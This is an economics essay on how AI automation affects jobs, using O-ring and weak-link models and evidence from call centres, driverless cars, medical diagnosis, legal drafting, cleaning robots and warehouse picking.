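| Reliability of each step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

A small difference in accuracy at each step of a job can become a large one over the whole job. If a job has ten steps and all of them must be right, a machine that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will fail about four times in ten, while a person who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will fail about once in ten. These figures overstate the problem in jobs where someone can notice and correct a mistake, or where a mistake does little harm, as when a report has a clumsy paragraph. They apply better to work such as building a bridge, where one bad weld may make it unusable.

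The same multiplication makes the remaining human steps more valuable as machines improve the others. Suppose a product is worth £1,000 if all ten steps succeed and nothing otherwise. If people do each of the first nine steps with 95 per cent reliability, raising the tenth from 95 to 99 per cent is worth about £25 per product. If machines do each of the first nine with 99.9 per cent reliability, the same improvement is worth about £40. Autor used this reasoning in 2015 to argue that automation raises "the value of the remaining human links", in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes.

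### Why automating nine tasks can help the worker

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to Kremer's model. A person who no longer has to do some tasks can spend longer on the others and do them better, which they call the focus mechanism. Suppose a job has n tasks, the worker has h hours to divide among them, and each hour spent on a task adds a to its quality. With the time divided equally, output is

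Y = (a · h/n)^n

If machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, output becomes

Y = θ^k · (a · h/(n − k))^(n−k)

Suppose a job has ten tasks, the worker has ten hours, and a equals 1. The worker spends an hour on each task, and output is 1. If machines then do nine of the tasks at a quality of 0.9, slightly worse than the worker did, the qualities of those nine tasks multiply to 0.39. But the worker can now spend all ten hours on the tenth task, which raises its quality to 10, so output rises to about 3.9. Output would rise even if the machines' quality were only 0.78.

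That example is the most favourable case for the focus mechanism, because quality grows in proportion to the time spent on a task, without limit. A lawyer who spends ten times as long on a client's strategy will rarely produce one that is ten times as good. If quality means reliability, a worker who already gets the tenth step right 95 per cent of the time can improve the final result by only about 5 per cent, however much time is freed. The mechanism should therefore matter most in jobs where people are short of time for difficult work, and least where they already do that work nearly as well as anyone could.

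Higher output per worker can also mean fewer workers. Imas gives the example of a company whose ten workers each make one calculator a day, until each becomes able to make ten. If customers want only slightly more calculators at the lower price, the company can dismiss almost all of its workers. If they want more than a hundred a day, it has to hire. The O-ring model explains why the remaining work may become more productive, but employment depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

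Pay also depends on which tasks software takes over, so it could rise in one job and fall in another with the same exposure score. Gans's 2026 essay *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes research by Autor and Neil Thompson on the expertise a job requires. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and pay can rise while employment falls. If it instead takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment can rise while pay falls.

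### When the tenth task falls

A worker's gain from the automation of nine tasks depends on machines being unable to do the tenth. In the example of the £1,000 product, if machines do nine steps with 99.9 per cent reliability and a person does the last with 99 per cent, the product is worth about £980 on average. Without the person it is worth nothing, so the company would pay up to £980, less its other costs, to have the last step done. Competition from other workers would normally keep pay well below that.

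Now suppose a machine can do the last step for £20 but gets it right only 90 per cent of the time. If the company used the machine, it would be left with about £870, so it will pay a person at most £110. That is almost nine-tenths less than the maximum before the machine was available, even if the company never uses it. If the machine's reliability rises to 99.9 per cent, the maximum falls to £11. This is the same ceiling on pay as in Susskind's model, and it can fall while the person still does the task better than any machine.

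Employers also have the strongest reason to automate the last task. Imas imagines a company spending $10 million to automate a single task. If people still do 19 other tasks in the job, the company has to keep the workers, but if it is the only task left, the company saves their entire wages. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that workers in O-ring jobs would become more and more valuable until they suddenly stopped being valuable.

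Other models also predict sudden changes. Gans and Goldfarb find that companies may automate several tasks at once even when the machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gain from automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps before and after it. If a person has to take the work back after each step, much of the time saved may be lost. In *Workflows and Automation*, automation is also delayed because people learn from one task how to do another. A lawyer who reads the documents may argue the case better, so she keeps reading some of them after software can do it. Automating the first few tasks in such a group hardly changes output, but automating the rest changes it more.

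If these models are right, years of stable employment are weak evidence that employment will stay stable. The number of people in a job could hold steady, or grow, while machines take over nearly all of its tasks.

Imas therefore thinks that people should worry more about the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores. A long-haul driver's job consists mostly of one task, while a consultant's consists of seven or eight that depend on one another. The comparison is useful, but the number of tasks depends on how finely one divides the work. Drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with breakdowns, and a researcher could count each of these as a separate task. The threat to drivers' jobs depends on whether a company can run the truck without anyone on board, which one can't determine by counting tasks.

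### Weak links in the whole economy

The economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to national output in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links."

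Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe output as

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. If σ is 0.5, for example, output is 1 divided by the sum of 1/Yᵢ. Take ten tasks with 10 units of each, which gives an output of 1. If machines could do unlimited amounts of five tasks, output would only double. With unlimited amounts of nine, it would reach 10 and stop there, because it can never exceed the amount of the tenth task. Only when machines can do unlimited amounts of the tenth does the ceiling disappear.

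In slides from Stanford (2026), Jones applies this formula to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and concludes that infinite software would make people only about 2 per cent richer. The calculation treats software as one task among many, which is less convincing for AI, because software that can do legal research or drive a truck takes over other tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI companies' dramatic ones to weak links. Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks.

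Jones and Tonetti's history supports Susskind on the importance of encroachment. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on another task, American businesses would have missed 87 per cent of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023. Better machines are of limited use on a fixed set of tasks, so most of the gain came from using them for more tasks. To find out which tasks companies automated each year, the two economists asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call a "heroic measurement", and their estimate depends on its answers.

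They also use the model to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060, once machines take over the last weak links. In this model, weak links delay the explosion but do not prevent it. Jones notes in other Stanford slides that until then the weak links are scarce and so earn high returns, which is good for workers if the weak links are people.

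### Capability and cost

People also keep some tasks that machines can do because the machines cost too much, as with the laundry-folding robots. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at the prices of the time, only 23 per cent of the wages paid for visual tasks was worth replacing with computer vision. A small business might save a few hours of visual work a week, which would not cover the cost of building and maintaining a system.

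That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because many companies no longer need to build their own system, but the logic still applies. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) compares the full cost of a person with that of an AI system, including the cost of expected mistakes. Suppose a system costs £1 million to develop and £2 each time it does a task, and its mistakes cost £3 per task on average, while a person costs £10 per task. The system is cheaper only if it does the task more than 200,000 times. A hospital group might reach that number even if a single clinic never would. A general-purpose model makes the threshold easier to reach, because its developer can spread the development cost over millions of customers.

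A company may decide not to use a cheap and accurate machine because of the mistakes it still makes. Gans models a company that can check an AI's answers or act on them unchecked. Suppose a right answer earns £100, a wrong one loses £20,000 and the AI is right 99 per cent of the time. Acting without a check loses £101 on average. With a £10 check that catches every mistake, the company makes £89 on average, but if the check costs £150, the AI isn't worth using. Gans concludes that if mistakes and checks are both expensive enough, companies will never use the AI, however accurate or cheap it becomes. That conclusion is too strong if the loss from a mistake is fixed. In this example, the company would profit from acting unchecked once accuracy passed about 99.5 per cent. A small improvement in an already accurate machine can therefore determine whether anybody uses it.

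### Whether AI has replaced workers so far

Call centres are a good place to look for machines replacing workers, because much of the work is conversation, which language models do well. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts global employment 5.3 per cent below its peak in December 2023. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved with other office and administrative employment until ChatGPT appeared. It then stalled or declined while other office employment kept growing.

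That comparison makes a general slump in office hiring an unlikely cause. It cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes specific to call centres, such as customers moving to websites and apps. The decline is also small for work that seems so exposed to AI. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the outsourcing industry in the Philippines was still expanding and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Both findings can be true because that industry includes much besides call centres, and work can shrink worldwide while growing in one country.

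The strongest evidence of an effect concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American provider of payroll software, to compare employment in occupations with high and low exposure to AI, allowing for changes that affected a whole company. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found that by June 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap had been 15 per cent. There was no such gap among experienced workers, and no widespread job loss across the economy.

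Companies appear to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and held steady or rose where they use it more as an aid. Employment also fell among young workers in jobs that rely on written, teachable knowledge, and rose among experienced workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge may therefore still help predict which workers companies replace first, even though machines can now do some of the work that depends on it.

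Payroll records accurately show who was employed, but not why. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology companies, and it kept widening after interest rates peaked, which weakens the explanations based on the technology sector and interest rates. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

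Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the effect in a US government household survey. In the summer of 2026, recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one as unemployed made no difference. Graduates who cannot become programmers may take other jobs, which would leave unemployment unchanged while employment in exposed occupations fell. The survey also includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a moderate effect.

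Evidence from outside the United States makes a purely American cause less likely. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a study by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey in which job advertisements for highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1 per cent. A change can show up in hiring figures before employment figures, because companies can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anybody. But companies may be advertising fewer jobs because they are cautious about the future, rather than because machines are already doing the work.

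Company profits show little sign that AI is replacing workers wholesale. In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before. But the survey records what managers believe, and profits are an indirect measure of replacement. If competing companies all cut their costs with AI, the savings may go to customers through lower prices.

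These studies suggest that AI has reduced hiring for some junior jobs but has not yet replaced workers on a large scale. They do not show whether the remaining tasks are protecting workers, as Gans and Goldfarb's model would imply, or whether companies are just slow to change. In the first case, workers might be earning more for the work that machines cannot do, while in the second, their replacement would only be delayed.

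### Coordinating and checking are tasks too

A defender of task encroachment can reply that the activities connecting a job's tasks are also work that machines can take on. Deciding that a letter is needed, checking a diagnosis and passing a file to the next department all produce output, so they are tasks by Susskind's definition. AI agents already do some of this work when they plan a project, divide it among copies of themselves and test the result. If encroachment weakens the complementing force, as Susskind argued in a Gresham College lecture, the last human task gains value only until a machine can do it.

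Machines could get round the O-ring problem by checking each other's work. If a job has ten steps and a machine does each with 95 per cent reliability, the whole job succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Adding a second machine that catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes makes each step 99.5 per cent reliable, and the job then succeeds 95 per cent of the time. But if the second machine is prone to the same mistakes as the first, it may catch only half of them, and the job succeeds 78 per cent of the time. Human checkers are valuable partly because people make different mistakes from machines, but they will lose that advantage if engineers can build machines whose mistakes differ enough from one another.

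Some of what holds organisations together is harder to describe as a task. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that companies allocate authority and settle conflicts, and that AI can help with this without replacing the people who do it. A manager's decision may end a dispute because both sides accept her right to make it. Such authority could keep people employed even if machines could make the same decisions, because it depends on whom others are willing to obey.

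The reply refutes the claim that interdependence is a permanent barrier. Both the O-ring and weak-link models allow a machine to do the last task, and in both the largest changes come when it does. But the reply makes encroachment harder to measure. If deciding, checking and coordinating all count as tasks, nobody can list all of a job's tasks in advance, and a statement such as "machines can do 90 per cent of this job" has no clear meaning. Narayanan's radiologists may be doing many things that no researcher has thought to list. A better test would be to give machines a whole job for several months, without people doing the parts they miss, and compare the finished work and its full cost with those of people doing the same job.

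## What became of the tasks once called out of reach

A fair test of the fixed boundary needs a list of tasks written before anyone knew which ones machines would master. The best-known is the table of examples that Autor and colleagues published in 2003. It contains five tasks they called routine and expected computers to take over, and seven they called non-routine and expected people to keep. Their text adds two more non-routine tasks, driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque.

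Decades can pass between the stages at which a machine first performs a task, does it reliably, comes into wide use and replaces human workers. The first cash machine opened in London in 1967, but American banks still employed about 600,000 tellers forty years later. The number had fallen to about 350,000 by 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after many customers had moved to online banking.

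The table below gives a rough score for each task as of late 2026. "Reliable" means machines do the task about as well as a competent worker in ordinary conditions.

| Task | First shown | Reliable? | In wide use? | Effect on human jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Called routine in 2003** | | | | |
| Calculation | 1940s | Yes | Yes | Almost nobody calculates by hand for a living |
| Record-keeping | 1950s | Yes | Yes | Fewer clerks, but about 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks remain in the US |
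| Repetitive customer service, such as a bank teller's | 1967 | Yes, for standard requests | Yes | Large fall, decades later |
| Picking and sorting | 1950s for mail | Sorting yes, picking partly | Sorting yes, picking partly | Millions of people still pick goods |
| Repetitive assembly | 1960s | Where parts arrive in fixed positions | In some industries | Large falls in some factories, little change in others |
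| **Called non-routine in 2003** | | | | |
| Forming and testing hypotheses | 2009 | In mathematics and parts of science | Growing | No clear fall |
| Medical diagnosis | 1970s | For some conditions | Mostly as an aid | No clear fall |
| Legal writing | About 2022 | For drafts that a lawyer checks | Mostly as an aid | No clear fall |
| Persuading and selling | 2020s | In written conversation | Partly | No clear fall |
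| Managing others | 2010s | For assigning work | In a few industries | No clear fall |
| Cleaning buildings | 2002 | For floors | For floors | Little |
| Truck driving | 2016 | On selected routes | No | Negligible |
| City driving | 2007 | In mapped parts of some cities | In some cities | Small and local |
| Reading handwriting on cheques | 1990s | Yes, if people take the unclear ones | Yes | Fewer clerks |

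The handwriting example was already out of date in 2003. In 1998, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and three colleagues had described a cheque reader that by 2003 was reading several million cheques a day. It used a neural network, the kind of program that Autor and colleagues had played down in a footnote. Banks required only that the machine read half of the cheques with an error rate below 1 per cent, and human operators handled the rest.

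In the 1990s the US Postal Service ran 55 centres where people typed in addresses from pictures of envelopes that its sorting machines could not read. It closed the centres as the machines improved, and by 2013 only two were left. People were also sending fewer letters, so better machines were only part of the reason for the closures.

### Driving

Autor and colleagues wrote about driving in city traffic, but the first vehicles Susskind cites against them did not drive in it. He writes that "a type of driverless car" appeared two years after their paper, though he concedes in a footnote that its level of autonomy was low. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a big advance on the previous year, when no vehicle got as far as eight miles. But the teams received the route in advance as a list of GPS points, and the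 course had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

In 2007 six vehicles completed another DARPA course, through a mock town with other cars on the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Susskind's other evidence in 2018 was that almost all major car companies were developing driverless cars, but several of those projects failed. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis in 2024. Susskind was right that machines would learn to drive in cities, but the evidence was still thin when he wrote.

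Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). The company completed about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to state data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows some of the crashes that injured someone, regardless of who was at fault.

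| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

The left turn across oncoming traffic that Levy and Murnane described takes place at an intersection. Waymo's figures do not separate left turns from other intersection crashes, but a car that handled left turns badly could hardly have an intersection crash rate 96 per cent below that of human drivers. Waymo found the same reduction in an earlier study of 56.7 million miles. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because even a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

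Waymo has an interest in the result, but its crash data come from reports that it must file with the federal regulator and that outsiders can check. The figures for human drivers come from police reports, which Waymo adjusts upwards because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes overall. The adjustment makes little difference at intersections, where Waymo would have about 95 per cent fewer without it.

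The comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the data come only from city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo has also driven too few miles for a precise comparison of fatal crashes. American drivers have a little over one per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three in the distance Waymo has covered.

People also still help driverless cars. Hubbard reports that remote staff assisted Waymo's cars in California at 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The company had also suspended freeway driving for more than two months before resuming at the end of July. In 2021 Susskind conceded that no driverless car could function without some human attention. This is still true of the fleet as a whole, although one person can now watch over many cars.

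The effect on jobs is small so far. If a full-time driver completes 100 rides a week, Waymo's Californian rides would have occupied about 3,600 drivers, but some of those rides replaced no driver's work because the passengers would not have travelled without the service. The business is also expensive. In the third quarter, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million. Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove in California that quarter. Human drivers may therefore keep much of the work for a while, even in cities where the machine is safer.

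Trucks are further behind, although most of their miles are on highways, which look simpler than city streets. A loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car, and a mistake at highway speed does more damage. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, describes an industry that has seemed close to success for years. By June 2026 the autonomous trucks of Aurora, one of the leading developers, had driven 440,000 miles, about as far as four long-haul drivers go in a year. Aurora has an agreement to supply 500 trucks to one freight company, and FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner hopes to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. These numbers are small compared with the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks.

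California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks in August, days after the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). If the union wins, the law could keep people driving trucks in the state regardless of what the machines can do.

### Medical diagnosis

Medical diagnosis was on the list even though a computer had done some of it in the 1970s. MYCIN, an expert system built at Stanford, used several hundred rules to identify the bacteria causing serious infections and recommend drugs. In a test published in 1979, outside specialists rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's doctors. No hospital used it for patients, partly because a doctor would have had to type in the details of every case.

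In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues trained the Stanford system for skin cancer, a neural network, on 129,450 images of skin conditions. They then compared it with dermatologists on photographs of marks already diagnosed by biopsy. The network learned patterns from the training images and applies them to new photographs without looking up past cases. Susskind's claim that the system works by searching past cases for similarities is therefore misleading.

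Its success was narrower than the headline suggested, because the dermatologists had to judge from photographs alone. In a clinic they can feel the mark, look at the rest of the skin and ask whether the mark has changed. The network may also have learned to detect rulers in the photographs. Susskind replies that it still appeared to outperform doctors on photographs it had not seen before. But doctors tend to measure the marks that worry them, so new photographs from similar clinics may contain rulers too.

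A test like this also differs from ordinary practice in the share of marks that are cancers. Suppose a system catches 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless marks. If half the marks in a test are cancers, nine out of ten of its warnings will be right. If only one mark in 50 is a cancer, as might happen when worried people send in photographs from home, then of 1,000 marks the system will flag 18 of the 20 cancers and 98 harmless ones. About five out of six warnings will then be false, although the system is as accurate as before.

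Some systems have since passed tests closer to real work. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's review. In a trial of 900 patients, it caught 87 per cent of those with more than mild damage and cleared about 90 per cent of the others. In 2025 NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments, conditionally approved DERM for sorting urgent skin-cancer referrals. The health service is using it while collecting more evidence, including on how well DERM works for people with darker skin.

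The evidence is better for breast screening than for skin cancer. MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, compared the usual practice of having two radiologists read each scan with a system in which software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists. A radiologist still looked at every scan, but the software cut the reading work by 44 per cent, and the radiologists who used it found 29 per cent more cancers.

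Language models can now also take a patient's history and suggest possible causes, which is closer to what a family doctor does. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Reviewers found that clinicians who had a language model checking their notes made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than those who did not. The clinicians made the decisions, so the study does not measure how well the model would do alone.

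What Autor and colleagues predicted in 2003 about employment has largely held for diagnosis. They expected computers to make doctors more productive, and the number of radiologists was still growing when Narayanan wrote about them in 2025. But machines now do some of the diagnosing themselves, mostly under a doctor's supervision, which contradicts the strong reading of the 2003 hypothesis, that machines could not do such work.

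### Legal writing and other mental work

To explain why language was hard for machines, Autor and colleagues quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who wrote in 1999 that language programs were "derailed by idioms, metaphors, convoluted syntax, or ungrammatical expressions". They noted that speech recognition could follow only rudimentary conversation and very few programs could form a persuasive argument. These were fair descriptions of the software of the time, but none of them fits the language models of 2026.

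*Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (Susskind, 2018) had already counted legal writing among the tasks that machines had taken over, on the grounds that most major law firms used document automation. A lawyer fills in a questionnaire, and the software inserts the matching clauses, which lawyers have written beforehand. Because people have spelled out every step, this part of legal writing is routine by the 2003 definition. The example did not show whether a machine could write an argument that nobody had prepared.

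The answer came a few years later, with language models. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had 127 American law students do realistic assignments, such as writing a memo to a client, with or without AI. Students using either of two AI tools worked much faster and produced better work on most of the assignments. One tool, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, introduced some false statements. The other retrieved legal sources before answering, and students who used it made about as many false statements as students working without AI. Both tools are well behind the best models of late 2026.

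False citations are the best-known weakness of legal drafting by AI. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025 a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court cases worldwide with similar problems. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for what it contains, so someone has to check the draft even when errors are rare. Because checking is quicker than writing, a firm may need fewer hours for the same number of filings. Whether it needs fewer lawyers depends on how many more filings clients want when filings become cheaper.

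Machines have formed and tested hypotheses since at least 2009, when Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a laboratory robot that proposed which yeast genes were responsible for certain enzymes, then designed and ran experiments to check. Adam worked in a narrow field and relied on a detailed model of yeast that people had built. AI systems now also prove mathematical results that people had left open, and suggest experiments in biology and chemistry. Mathematics suits AI well because a computer can check a proof, whereas a biologist may need months in a laboratory to test one idea.

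Persuasion, the core skill of selling that Autor and colleagues named, is no longer beyond machines. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the debates that were not tied. Selling still involves more than a short written debate, since a customer may want to try the product or may buy because of a long relationship with the seller.

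Managing people has changed least, although ride-hailing apps assign work to drivers, set their pay and suspend those with low ratings, which dispatchers or supervisors used to do. Most managers also hire people, settle disputes and take responsibility for results, and employers have handed little of this to software. American employers have more managers than they did in 2003.

### Cleaning and personal care

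iRobot put its first robot vacuum cleaner, the Roomba, on sale in 2002, a year before Autor and colleagues listed cleaning as non-routine. The Roomba and its successors sold in the tens of millions. In 2019 Walmart announced plans to use robotic floor scrubbers in more than 1,800 of its stores. Floors are the easiest part of a janitor's job to automate because a machine can cover them without picking anything up. Janitors also empty bins, wipe taps, refill soap and move chairs to clean behind them. The United States still employs more than 2 million janitors and building cleaners.

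Robots are beginning to attempt this other work. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It put dishes in the sink and straightened bedding, but it was slow and often made mistakes. Later that year 1X, another robotics company, began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot and said a remote operator could guide it through chores it had not learned. By the standards used here, such robots have demonstrated cleaning but have not done it reliably.

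Low pay makes employers slower to replace cleaners, as it does with people who fold laundry. A robot that did half of a cleaner's work might cost more than the wages it saved, whereas one that did half of a surgeon's could pay for itself. Robotic cleaning is therefore rare partly because of cost, as well as robots' limited ability. But ability still seems to be a serious obstacle, because there are few capable cleaning robots even where wages are high or the work is dangerous.

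A later list, which Autor and Dorn published in 2013, included personal care. Susskind replied by citing two robots, the toy seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright observed both in a Japanese care home, along with a machine for lifting residents. He found that the machines tended to create work for the staff, who had to move, clean and supervise them, and the staff eventually stopped using the lifting machine. A 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions found that only about one in ten had introduced any care robot. SoftBank stopped producing Pepper in 2020 after making about 27,000.

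Care is therefore the clearest failure among Susskind's examples. Automation had a good chance of succeeding in Japan, which had an old population, a shortage of carers and generous government funding. In the United States, jobs for home health and personal care aides have grown to about 4 million, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects them to keep growing quickly. Some of the difficulty is physical, since helping a frail person out of a bath requires both strength and a delicate touch, and a mistake can break a hip. Another difficulty may be that residents want human company.

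### Table-waiting and birds

Autor and Dorn also listed taking orders and waiting at tables. The restaurant tablets that Susskind cites against them took over ordering and payment, but not carrying plates, clearing tables or noticing that a customer had been given the wrong dish. Wheeled robots now carry food to tables in some restaurants, but a waiter or the customer usually lifts it off. More than 2 million Americans still work as waiters. Autor and Dorn were wrong about taking orders but have been largely right about the rest of the work.

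Naming a bird from a fleeting glimpse is a cleaner test because it is a single task. Susskind cites Merlin, an app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology whose photo feature came out in 2015. It could identify about 400 North American species from a photograph and the date and place of the sighting. A photograph can be examined for longer than a glimpse allows, and in 2021 Susskind acknowledged that the app could not recognise some birds. Even so, the difficulty in Autor's example was that people cannot say how they recognise a bird, and the app overcame it. This had little effect on jobs because almost nobody names birds for a living.

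### Routine tasks that people still do

The 2003 table was also wrong in the other direction. Autor and colleagues classed picking and sorting as routine and predicted "substantial substitution". Machines do sort most letters and many parcels, but more than 2.5 million Americans work as stockers and order fillers, and a large part of their job is moving goods from shelves into boxes or onto other shelves.

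The instructions for picking are easy to write down: go to this bin, take one tube of toothpaste, put it in that box. To follow them, a worker has to find the tube among other objects, work out how to grip it and pull it free without crushing anything beside it. People can do this but can't explain how, so the task is tacit by the authors' own definition. They seem to have judged it by the instructions a worker receives and overlooked the seeing and handling needed to follow them.

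Amazon, which has spent more on robotic picking than almost anyone, ran a contest for picking robots from 2015 to 2017. The winning robot in 2016 picked about 100 items an hour, compared with about 400 for a person, and failed on roughly one attempt in six. In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that can handle about three-quarters of the kinds of item in its warehouses. That summer the company deployed its millionth robot, while employing about 1.5 million people. Most of the robots move shelves or packages, and many of the people pick items.

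Automation can still eliminate jobs without layoffs if companies hire fewer people than they otherwise would have. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported on internal documents in which Amazon's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

Assembly is similar. Robots have welded and painted car bodies for decades, because the bodies are rigid and always arrive in exactly the same place. Workers still install most of the cables, seats and trim. In 2018 Tesla fell far behind its production targets for the Model 3 after trying to automate more of this work than other carmakers did. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation" had been a mistake and that "humans are underrated". Foxconn, which assembles phones for Apple, announced in 2011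 that it would install a million robots within three years, but installed far fewer.

### What kind of boundary is left

Machines now do at least part of every task on the list, which refutes the strong reading of the ALM hypothesis and is what Susskind would have expected. The list is good evidence of encroachment if the term means that machines become able to do more of what people do, but much weaker evidence if it means that machines replace people. Among the nine tasks that Autor and colleagues called non-routine, only reading handwriting has clearly lost a large share of its human workers.

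The weaker claim, that routine tasks are easier to automate than others, holds for mental work. Computers took over calculation and most record-keeping decades before they could write a legal argument, and clerks' jobs declined as a result. For manual work, whether a task is routine is a poor guide to how easily it can be automated. Picking goods such as toothpaste was supposed to be easier to automate than city driving, but people still do most of the picking, while a driverless taxi service now operates in 15 cities.

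The list divides better by the kind of handling a task requires than by whether the task was called routine. Machines do worst at tasks that require hands able to deal with varied objects or bodies, such as emptying bins, lifting patients, clearing tables, picking mixed goods and fitting cables. Driving requires a machine to see and react, but the only manipulation involved is turning a wheel and pressing pedals. This is close to the perception and manipulation bottleneck that Frey and Osborne described in 2013, except that manipulation is the main obstacle here.

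The proposed boundary at manipulation was drawn to fit results already known, and it has not yet been tested. The delay also has ordinary explanations. Language models could learn from an enormous amount of existing text, while nobody had kept comparable records of what hands feel and do. Large investments in general-purpose robots also began only in the last few years. If robots remained clumsy after another decade or two of heavy spending and plentiful data, the case for a lasting boundary would be much stronger, but Vulcan's progress with warehouse goods is evidence against one.

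The list also overstates how much work people have kept. Calculation is one task, but cleaning buildings and managing others each involve dozens, and a machine can take over several of these without changing the entry's score by much. Three economists chose the list's few examples for their clarity, so the fraction of them that machines have mastered is not an estimate of the fraction of all work machines can do.

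## How evenly and how predictably machines advance

Machines' advance across all work could be steady even if nobody can say which task they will master next. Similarly, an insurer can predict quite accurately how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

### From theory to exposure scores

From about 2018, economists who no longer trusted theories about the limits of machines began to measure what machines could do. Three of their measures became widely used, and all start from O\*NET, the US government database of occupations that Frey and Osborne had used.

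Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built the AI Occupational Impact measure from AI's record on standard tests. They sorted the tests into fields such as image recognition and translation, and linked each field to similar human abilities. An occupation scored highly if it relied on abilities in which AI had recently improved.

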